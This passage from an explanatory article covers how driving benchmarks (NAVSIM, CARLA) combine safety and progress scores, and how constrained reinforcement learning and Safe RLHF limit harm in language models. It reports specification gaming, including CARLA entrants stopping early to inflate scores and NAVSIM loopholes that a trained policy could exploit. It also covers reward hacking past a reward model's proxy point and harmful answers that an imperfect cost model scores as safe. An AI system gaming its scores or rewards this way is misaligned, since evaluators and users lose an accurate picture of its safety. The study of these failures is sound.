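NAVSIM's second version multiplies by two more terms, for driving in the permitted direction and obeying traffic lights. According to *SparseDriveV2* (2026), the benchmark's weighted average has five components, with weights of 5 each for progress and time to collision and 2 each for lane keeping and two kinds of comfort. At least one of the multiplied terms allows partial credit. *FPD-Drive* (2026) gives the direction term as 1 for less than 2 metres of wrong-way driving, 0.5 for 2 to 6 metres and 0 beyond that.

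Two invented drives show the effect of multiplying. The fast one scores 1.0 for progress, 1.0 for keeping pace with traffic and 0.9 for comfort, but has a collision. The slow one scores 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9, with no collision. The product in the table is the average of these three scores multiplied by a collision factor.

| Formula | Fast, with collision | Slow, without | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four scores, equal weights | 0.725 | 0.60 | Fast |
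| Average, collision weight doubled | 0.58 | 0.68 | Slow |
| Product, after hitting a car (factor 0) | 0 | 0.47 | Slow |
| Product, after hitting a lamp post (factor 0.5) | 0.48 | 0.47 | Fast |

In the average, the ranking changes when the collision weight exceeds 1.5 times that of each other component. No component can exceed 1, so a collision would be decisive if its weight were larger than all the others combined. Waymo's doubled weight is only 2/11 of the total. In the product, a factor of 0 makes a collision decisive without such a weight, but a factor of 0.5 only halves the score. The fast drive still scores higher after this halving because it is more than twice as good on everything else.

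### A gate in each scene, an average over all of them

NAVSIM passes the first of Knox and colleagues' checks because a car that stays parked, with nothing else wrong, scores 7/12, or 0.58, while one that hits a road user scores 0. But a car that otherwise drives perfectly can crash in up to 42% of scenes and still have a higher average score than the parked car. In NAVSIM's second version, the parked car scores 11/16, or 0.69, because it also does well on the added components, and the limit on crashes falls to 31% of scenes.

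This is possible because NAVSIM averages the scores of separate scenes, so a rare 0 lowers the average only slightly, as with the product that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Over 100 scenes, or less than seven minutes of driving, a planner that averages 0.90 when it doesn't crash can offset one crash by making about 2 percentage points more progress in each of the other 99 scenes.

### When stopping early beats finishing

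The CARLA simulator has a public leaderboard with much longer routes, often around 10 km, on which a car can commit many infractions. Until 2025, its formula multiplied the score again for each one. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* define it as

score = R · p₁^n₁ · p₂^n₂ · …

where R is the percentage of the route completed, n is the number of infractions of each type and p is the factor for that type. The current formula, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, adds the infractions before dividing:

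score = R / (1 + c₁·n₁ + c₂·n₂ + …)

| Infraction | Factor p, version 2.0 | Coefficient c, version 2.1 | Share of score kept after one, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

A single infraction costs about the same in both versions, but the difference grows quickly with more of them. Suppose a car hits another vehicle once per kilometre on a 10 km route:

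| Distance driven | Collisions | Score, version 2.0 | Score, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 km | 2 | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 5 km | 5 | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| 10 km | 10 | 0.6 | 12.5 |

Under the old formula, this car scores highest if it stops after 2 km. Driving a third kilometre raises R by half, but the extra collision removes 40% of the score. Each kilometre adds a fixed amount to R, while each infraction removes a fixed share of the score, so a car that keeps making mistakes eventually loses more than it gains by driving further.

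In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) calculated how far a car should drive before stopping to maximise its expected score. If penalties multiply the score by a factor I for each kilometre driven, the expected score after d kilometres is proportional to d · I^d, which is highest at d = −1/ln I. This distance doesn't depend on the length of the route, unless the route ends first. On routes of about 10 km, stopping early raises the expected score if I is below 0.907, which corresponds to hitting a vehicle more than about once every 5 km.

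They estimated I at 0.43 for their own system, which put the best stopping point at 1.18 km. For the official competition, they programmed the car to stop after 1.5 km, and it came second in the track for cars without a detailed map. On the validation routes, the same system completed 68.5% of the route and scored 0.96 out of 100 without an early stop. When it stopped after about 1 km, it completed 11.5% and scored 5.10.

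Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that every good entry used early stopping, explicitly or implicitly, because none completed more than 18.1% of its routes. Low completion alone doesn't prove this, since a car can also get stuck. But the organisers confirmed on the CARLA website that participants had discovered the strategy over time and were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their systems. The organisers introduced the new formula in March 2025 to end this.

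If infractions occur at a steady rate, driving further always raises the score under the new formula. But stopping before an unusually dangerous stretch can still give a higher score than continuing. A car that has covered half its route without an infraction has 50 points, and if it would hit two vehicles in the second half, finishing would lower its score to 41.7. Stopping there would be sensible on a real road, but it is a problem for a benchmark because the organisers want to see how the car handles the whole route.

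The correction also reduced the penalty for repeated collisions. An eleventh collision with a vehicle used to remove 40% of the remaining score, but now removes about 8%. In the example above, finishing the route with ten collisions scores twice as much as stopping after one. In both versions, a parked car scores 0 and a car that hits a vehicle and stops halfway scores about 30, so CARLA's score fails the crash-or-idle check that NAVSIM passes.

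The coefficients don't capture a collision's full effect on the score, however. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that collisions often block the route or cause a timeout, so they also reduce R.

Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed multiplying route completion by I, the share kept per kilometre, instead of by a penalty that accumulates over the whole drive. The car in the example would get 30 points for half the route and 60 for all of it, compared with 11.1 and 12.5 under CARLA's new formula. Their version rewards finishing much more but, like CARLA's, it penalises the frequency of collisions and no longer their total number.

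### Training on the benchmark score

Researchers now train some planners on the same score they use to evaluate them. *FlowR2A* (2026) uses the NAVSIM score both to construct its reward and to evaluate the result. The advantage is that training and testing trade objectives off at the same rates, but the evaluation can't reveal what the score's formula leaves out.

Other developers adapt the score. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) bases its reward weights on the relative importance of NAVSIM's components and adds a small weight, 0.1, for imitating human drivers. Qwen-Drive, which *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) examines, uses weights of 6 for progress, 4 for time to collision and 2 for comfort. This raises progress from 42% to 50% of the average and lowers time to collision from 42% to 33%. Qwen-Drive is also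 rewarded for staying close to the human driver's path, which may prevent odd behaviour that scores well.

Training on several objectives can raise the total score. In *EvaDrive* (2025), adding a multi-objective reward to an otherwise unchanged planner raised its NAVSIM score from 88.1 to 91.7 out of 100. The human drivers in the recordings score about 95, so this closed roughly half the gap between the planner and the humans. The total doesn't show how much of the gain came from fewer collisions and how much from more progress.

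The product is also hard to learn from as a reward. Girgis and colleagues trained directly on the score from NAVSIM's second version with GRPO, in addition to the weighted sums described earlier. Any full violation of a multiplied term makes the reward 0, and they report that this can leave training with too little signal and make it unstable. For example, if every sampled drive in a group leaves the road, all of them get 0, and the policy learns nothing from the difference between leaving it by a few centimetres and leaving it by several metres. A weighted sum would still reflect differences in the other components.

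A trained policy could exploit some of NAVSIM's rules. The simulation ends after four seconds, so a plan that leads to trouble in the sixth may lose no points. The other road users don't react, and NAVSIM doesn't count a stationary car as at fault in a collision, so stopping abruptly in front of a following car may lose points only for progress and comfort. According to *Vault* (2026), NAVSIM's second version cancels the penalty on many components if the human driver broke the same rule in that scene. This avoids penalising a planner for map errors or justified exceptions, but it also lets the planner break the rule without penalty. By contrast, the cap on progress removes any extra reward for driving faster than the reference planner.

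These loopholes follow from the rules, but it is less clear how often trained planners use them. *When the Score Becomes the Target* examines whether the score is valid by comparing three planners, Qwen-Drive, ReCogDrive and NoRD, before and after reinforcement learning. The best-documented exploit of a driving benchmark is probably still stopping early in CARLA, though in Zimmerlin and colleagues' case the developers reasoned it out rather than the car learning it.

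### How human drivers weigh safety and progress

Driving benchmarks differ on whether progress should be able to make up for danger. *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2023) examines how people combine progress and safety, using drone recordings of 1,667 encounters at a busy intersection, 2,441 at a roundabout and 288 at a pedestrian crossing. In each encounter, a driver either waited or went ahead.

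The researchers gave every possible outcome a safety value and a progress value between −1 and 1, and compared two rules:

- A weighted sum of safety and progress.
- Safety first, up to a threshold. An outcome counts by its safety value if that is at or below the threshold, and by its progress value otherwise.

For each encounter, they looked for a weight or threshold that would make the driver's actual choice the best one. In their example, a driver wants to turn right while an oncoming car speeds up. Waiting has a safety value of 0.5 and a progress value of 0.1, while turning has a safety value of −0.9 and a progress value of 1. Waiting is the best choice under a weighted sum if the safety weight is at least 0.39, and under the threshold rule if the threshold is −0.9 or higher.

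The answer also depends on how drivers think about each other. The researchers tried three models. In the first, each driver chooses the best response to what the other does. In the second, drivers consider only the best outcome that could follow from each action, and in the third, only the worst. The table gives the share of encounters each rule could explain.

| Place | Weighted sum, all models | Threshold, best response | Threshold, other two models |
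|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 100% | 68% | 72% |
| Roundabout | 100% | 96.9% | 57% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 100% | 100% | 64–67% |

The perfect result for the weighted sum is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sum with a free weight for every encounter can fit almost any choice that is better than the alternative on at least one objective. The estimated weights were mostly close to one extreme or the other, as if drivers had considered either safety or progress but seldom both. Sarkar and colleagues found that the weights differed significantly between speed levels in 72% of comparisons, and the thresholds, which were mostly near 0, in 42%. Where there was a difference, faster drivers had lower safety weights and lower thresholds.

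As a harder test, the researchers trained a decision-tree model on 80% of the encounters to estimate the weight or threshold from the speed and the situation, then used those estimates to predict whether drivers in the other 20% would wait or go. Both rules did better than a sum with fixed equal weights, whichever model of drivers' reasoning the researchers used. The weighted sum was more accurate at the intersection and the roundabout, and the threshold rule was more accurate at the pedestrian crossing, where drivers are more cautious.

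A stricter version of the threshold rule might have done better elsewhere. Like Meta's switch, the rule as written can compare one action's safety with another's progress and so favour the less safe action.

The study describes how people drive, which doesn't prove that a car should drive the same way, and it relies on the researchers' own scales for safety and progress. Still, it gives little support for using one fixed trade-off between the two in all traffic. The weighted sum predicted human choices well only when its weights could change with the situation, and a threshold predicted them better near pedestrians.

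## Safety as a limit with a learned weight

The threshold rule that predicted drivers' choices near pedestrians needs no weight. A designer can train a policy in a similar way, by setting a limit on harm and maximising performance within it. This limit is a *constraint*, and the usual form of the problem is

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R is its average reward and J_C is its average cost, a measure of the harm it does. The *budget* d is the highest average cost the designer will accept.

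Training still needs a single number to raise, and the *Lagrangian* provides one:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

For a policy within the budget, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals J_R. For a policy over the budget, L falls without limit as λ rises. Maximising the lowest value of L over λ therefore selects the policy with the highest J_R within the budget.

In practice, training alternates between the policy and λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*. While λ stays fixed, λ·d is the same for every policy, so maximising L amounts to maximising the weighted sum J_R − λ·J_C. The multiplier is thus the weight on harm, and it sets the exchange rate between reward and cost. To lower L, λ has to move in the direction of the excess cost:

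new λ = max(0, λ + η·(J_C − d))

The step size η determines how fast the weight changes. The weight rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls while the policy is below it.

### The delivery robot on a budget

Policy A for the delivery robot takes 300 seconds per delivery and causes 40 incidents a month, while policy B takes 320 seconds and causes 25. Suppose the team doesn't choose an exchange rate and instead allows 30 incidents a month. The loss is now time plus λ times incidents, which is lower for A if λ is below 1.33 and lower for B if it is above. Starting at λ = 1 with η = 0.01, training goes as follows:

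| Step | λ | Policy with lower loss | Incidents relative to budget | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | A | +10 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.30 | A | +10 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.40 | B | −5 | 1.35 |
| 6 | 1.35 | B | −5 | 1.30 |

Steps 4 to 6 then repeat forever. The robot uses A for one third of the time and B for the rest, which averages exactly 30 incidents and 313 seconds.

For any budget between 25 and 40 incidents, the weight λ settles around 1.33 seconds per incident, because the two policies have the same combined loss at that weight. With a budget above 40, λ falls to zero and incidents no longer affect training. With a budget below 25, neither policy complies and λ keeps rising. The learned weight therefore depends on which policies are available, not on how bad an incident is. The team can still use it to see how much the budget slows deliveries, since allowing one more incident a month would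 save 1.33 seconds per delivery.

A budget is also easier to discuss than a weight because it is measured in incidents per month. Recording time in minutes would divide λ by 60 without changing which policies meet the budget.

### Options that no weight selects

Suppose a system can handle each case in one of three ways, with performance and safety scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). The third is the kind of compromise that Vamplew and colleagues describe as impossible to select with any weights. Learning the weight doesn't help, because training still maximises a weighted sum at every step.

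A floor of 0.4 on safety in every case does select the third option, because the floor rules out the first and the third performs better than the second. A floor of 0.4 on average safety gives a different result, because the system can mix options. Using the first option in 60% of cases and the second in 40% gives an average safety of 0.4 and an average performance of 0.6.

A limit on the worst cases, or *tail risk*, falls between these two floors. One common measure of tail risk, conditional value at risk, is the average over a chosen worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 10%.

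| Floor of 0.4 applies to | Best mix of options | Average performance | Cases with safety below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average safety | First 60%, second 40% | 0.60 | 60% |
| Average of the worst 10% of cases | Third 98.9%, first 1.1% | 0.456 | 1.1% |
| Every case | Third 100% | 0.45 | 0% |

On a graph of performance against safety, the third option lies inside the line that joins the other two. A weighted sum can't select it, because it can only select points on the outer edge. It also can't select a particular mix of the first two options. With equal weights, both options and every mix of them score 0.5, so a 60:40 mix scores the same as a 90:10 mix.

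A limit on average harm stops performance gains, however large, from justifying harm above the limit, but it lets extra safety in one situation offset harm in another. A chatbot that refuses many innocent questions could meet the limit and still give dangerous answers elsewhere. Training would also tend to use up the permitted harm wherever it improves performance most. This is reasonable for scratches on a delivery robot, where 30 a month cost much the same whenever they happen. It is much harder to defend when different people suffer the harm, since someone who gets dangerous medical advice gains nothing from a chatbot's caution with somebody else.

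### Zero duality gap and its conditions

Training with a learned weight solves the problem in reverse order, first finding the best policy for each λ and then the λ that makes the resulting L lowest. This lowest value is at least the best reward achievable within the budget, and any difference between the two is the *duality gap*. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for average constraints if all rewards are bounded and at least one policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition).

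The proof relies on mixing policies. For any two policies and any fraction, there is a third policy whose average score on every component lies that fraction of the way between theirs. In the example, the highest L for a given λ is the larger of 1 and λ, minus 0.4λ. This is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.6, the performance of the 60:40 mix. If the floor applies to every case, the best performance is 0.45 and the gap is 0.15, so the theorem doesn't extend to case-by-case limits. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives another exception, a problem whose gap is non-zero because the limit must hold under the worst plausible behaviour of the environment.

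Paternain and colleagues also proved that the gap stays small for a neural network that can closely approximate any policy. They caution that commonly used networks often can't, since many output only an average action and perhaps its spread. Their training method also assumes that reinforcement learning finds a nearly optimal policy for each λ.

They tested it on an agent that could reach its goal over either of two bridges and had to avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. The agent learned to take the safe detour. The gap almost vanished when they solved for the best policy exactly at each λ, and shrank more slowly when they took a single training step instead. An agent with a very coarse representation of its surroundings failed to learn the task.

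### Why the weight can keep oscillating

A zero gap doesn't guarantee that any value of λ leads training to the right policy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that moves between three rooms. From the middle room it must go to one of the side rooms, and from a side room it can stay or return to the middle. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each side room and otherwise as much as possible in the middle. Choosing each move by coin toss achieves this, with a third of the time in each room.

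Suppose a step in the middle room earns 1 point and a step in a side room earns that room's multiplier, λ. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the middle at every opportunity and spends half its time there. If either is above 1, the agent stays permanently in the side room with the higher multiplier. If both are exactly 1, every policy scores the same, so the reward does not favour tossing the coin over any other policy.

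During training, the multipliers therefore rise and fall around 1 and the policy keeps switching. The agent's average over time meets both limits, but no single policy does, so stopping training at an arbitrary point can leave a policy that breaks them. In one experiment, the agent took about 8,000 runs to switch policies after λ passed 1, because it first had to relearn what to do. Delays like this make the temporary violations larger.

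Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by giving the multiplier λ to the policy as an input and continuing to update it after training. λ then records how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement. This suits a robot that patrols an area indefinitely. Language-model developers usually release one fixed model, so they need the final policy to meet the limit on its own.

With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy changes gradually as λ changes instead of jumping from one extreme to the other. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives a formula for this policy at any fixed λ. Training can still overshoot because it only approximates the best policy and estimates the average cost from a limited number of answers.

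### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach to language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when workers gave a single overall preference.

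The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. Rankings alone would leave the cost model's zero point arbitrary, as with any Bradley-Terry score, so a cost budget would be meaningless. They therefore also trained the cost model on the safety labels, so that cost is positive for unsafe answers and negative for safe ones.

"Safe RLHF" originally aimed to keep the cost of every answer at or below 0. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so the researchers limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the second and third. They started from Alpaca-7B, an openly available model, and trained new reward and cost models in each round. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest model and added to the training prompts those that exposed its weaknesses.

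"Safe RLHF" updates the logarithm of λ, the weight on cost, so λ never falls to exactly zero. It also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ to keep the training steps at a steady size. When λ rises from 1 to 3, helpfulness's share of the total weight falls from 50% to 25%.

The crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds. In ratings by human judges, the final model's Elo rating, a score based on pairwise comparisons, was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original. Much of the improvement may come from the new data and the attacks, since the team changed these along with λ.

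The comparison with fixed weights better isolates the effect of the learned weight. Dai and colleagues trained models on reward minus ν times cost, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced models, but GPT-4, which judged the answers, still preferred those from the model with the learned weight.

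This result is a little surprising, because Paternain and colleagues' theorem implies that fixed and learned weights can reach the same trade-offs. The seven fixed weights tested may not have included the best one. Alternatively, a weight that changes during training may lead to a better policy than a constant one, since real training doesn't find the optimum for either. A run with the weight fixed at the final value of λ would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

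### When the cost model is wrong

The limit applies to the cost model's score, which is only an estimate of harm. Dai and colleagues' cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test answers as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only about 85% in the second and third rounds, perhaps because the attacks had produced harder cases.

Errors in the cost model can do more damage with a learned weight than with a fixed one. If the cost model scores a harmful answer as safe, that answer gets too little penalty under either method. With a learned weight, the error also lowers the estimated average cost, so λ falls and the penalty shrinks for every harmful answer, including those scored correctly. Training also favours harmful answers that are scored as safe, because they bring reward without using up the budget.

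Negative costs cause a similar problem even when the scores are accurate. If 90 answers have a cost of −5 and 10 have a cost of +15, the average is −3, which meets the stricter limit even though a tenth of the answers are seriously harmful. Scoring safe answers 0 and harmful ones 1 would avoid this. An average limit of 0.01 would then allow at most 1% of answers to be harmful, but those could all concern the same dangerous topic. A separate limit for each topic, with its own multiplier, would prevent that.

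Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, use limits to deal with unreliable scores. They train the model to reach but not exceed the *proxy point*, the score at which reward hacking starts to make the answers worse.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of the real one, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers averaged several other automatic measures of quality and variety as a stand-in for human ratings. Both scores had proxy points, but the best pair of values differed from the proxy points they found by raising each score separately.

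Their most successful method kept the model as close as possible to its starting point while requiring both scores to equal their proxy points. The multipliers could become negative, so training pushed a score back down if it rose above its proxy point. The method beat a weighted sum with weights tuned over 10 runs, and it was more stable when they trained for three times as long. Setting the limits 10% higher or lower gave worse results.

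The multipliers were unstable, so the researchers kept them within fixed bounds. Even then, some optimiser settings left a weight high for too long after the model had met its limit. The method also needs occasional access to the true measure of quality. The experiments involved no safety score, but if cost models behave similarly, the strictest budget may not give the safest model, because it could push training into a region where the cost model is no longer reliable.

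### Constrained training in 2025 and 2026

Average limits are still the standard approach for language models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Dai and colleagues' objective as the standard one and uses their published reward and cost models to train a model with 70 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of Alpaca-7B. *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026) applies the same idea to fine-tuning on a new task, minimising the task loss while limiting average misalignment. Meta's switch and OpenAI's product don't use a learned weight.

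Much of the recent work tries to make constrained training more predictable or reduce the compute it needs. Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises the memory and computation this takes. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) avoids fitting reward models and proves that its two algorithms converge, noting that earlier approaches had only experimental support. The optimistic primal-dual method mentioned above also has a proof, which applies to the final policy rather than to an average of policies from different stages of training. This method uses fixed weights for objectives that may be traded off and learns multipliers for those with a required level.

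*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the usual guarantees apply only to an average over training, and that averaging the parameters of a large model isn't possible. It replaces the learned weight with a large fixed one that applies only to cost above the budget. For the robot, the loss would be time plus ρ times the number of incidents beyond 30. With any ρ above 1.33, the best mix has exactly 30 incidents, so the team doesn't need to find an exact weight. The budget still applies to the average rather than to each answer. According to the paper, a limit on each answer would make training brittle by forcing it to concentrate on the worst violation among all possible answers.

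A limit that applies to every possible answer is very hard to train for, because a language model gives almost every answer some small probability. Limits on tail risk are more practical, but estimating the worst 0.1% of answers takes thousands of samples and a cost model that is accurate on unusual answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses a different uncertainty, pointing out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. Even a model that was almost certain to meet a limit on the average could still give a few very harmful answers.

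*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the limit to training. Some methods learn by testing slightly altered policies on people, and these policies could be harmful even if the final one is safe. The paper's method is designed to keep every policy it runs within the limits, with high probability.

Developers can also apply a limit when the model answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and calibrates λ for choosing among several candidate answers. In its tests, this performed nearly as well as methods that retrain the model. The method limits the average cost, but the same setup could limit the cost of every answer by discarding candidates whose cost is too high, picking the most helpful of the rest, and declining if none remain. Safe answers could then no longer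 offset harmful ones in the average, but a harmful answer would still get through if the cost model mistook it for a safe one.
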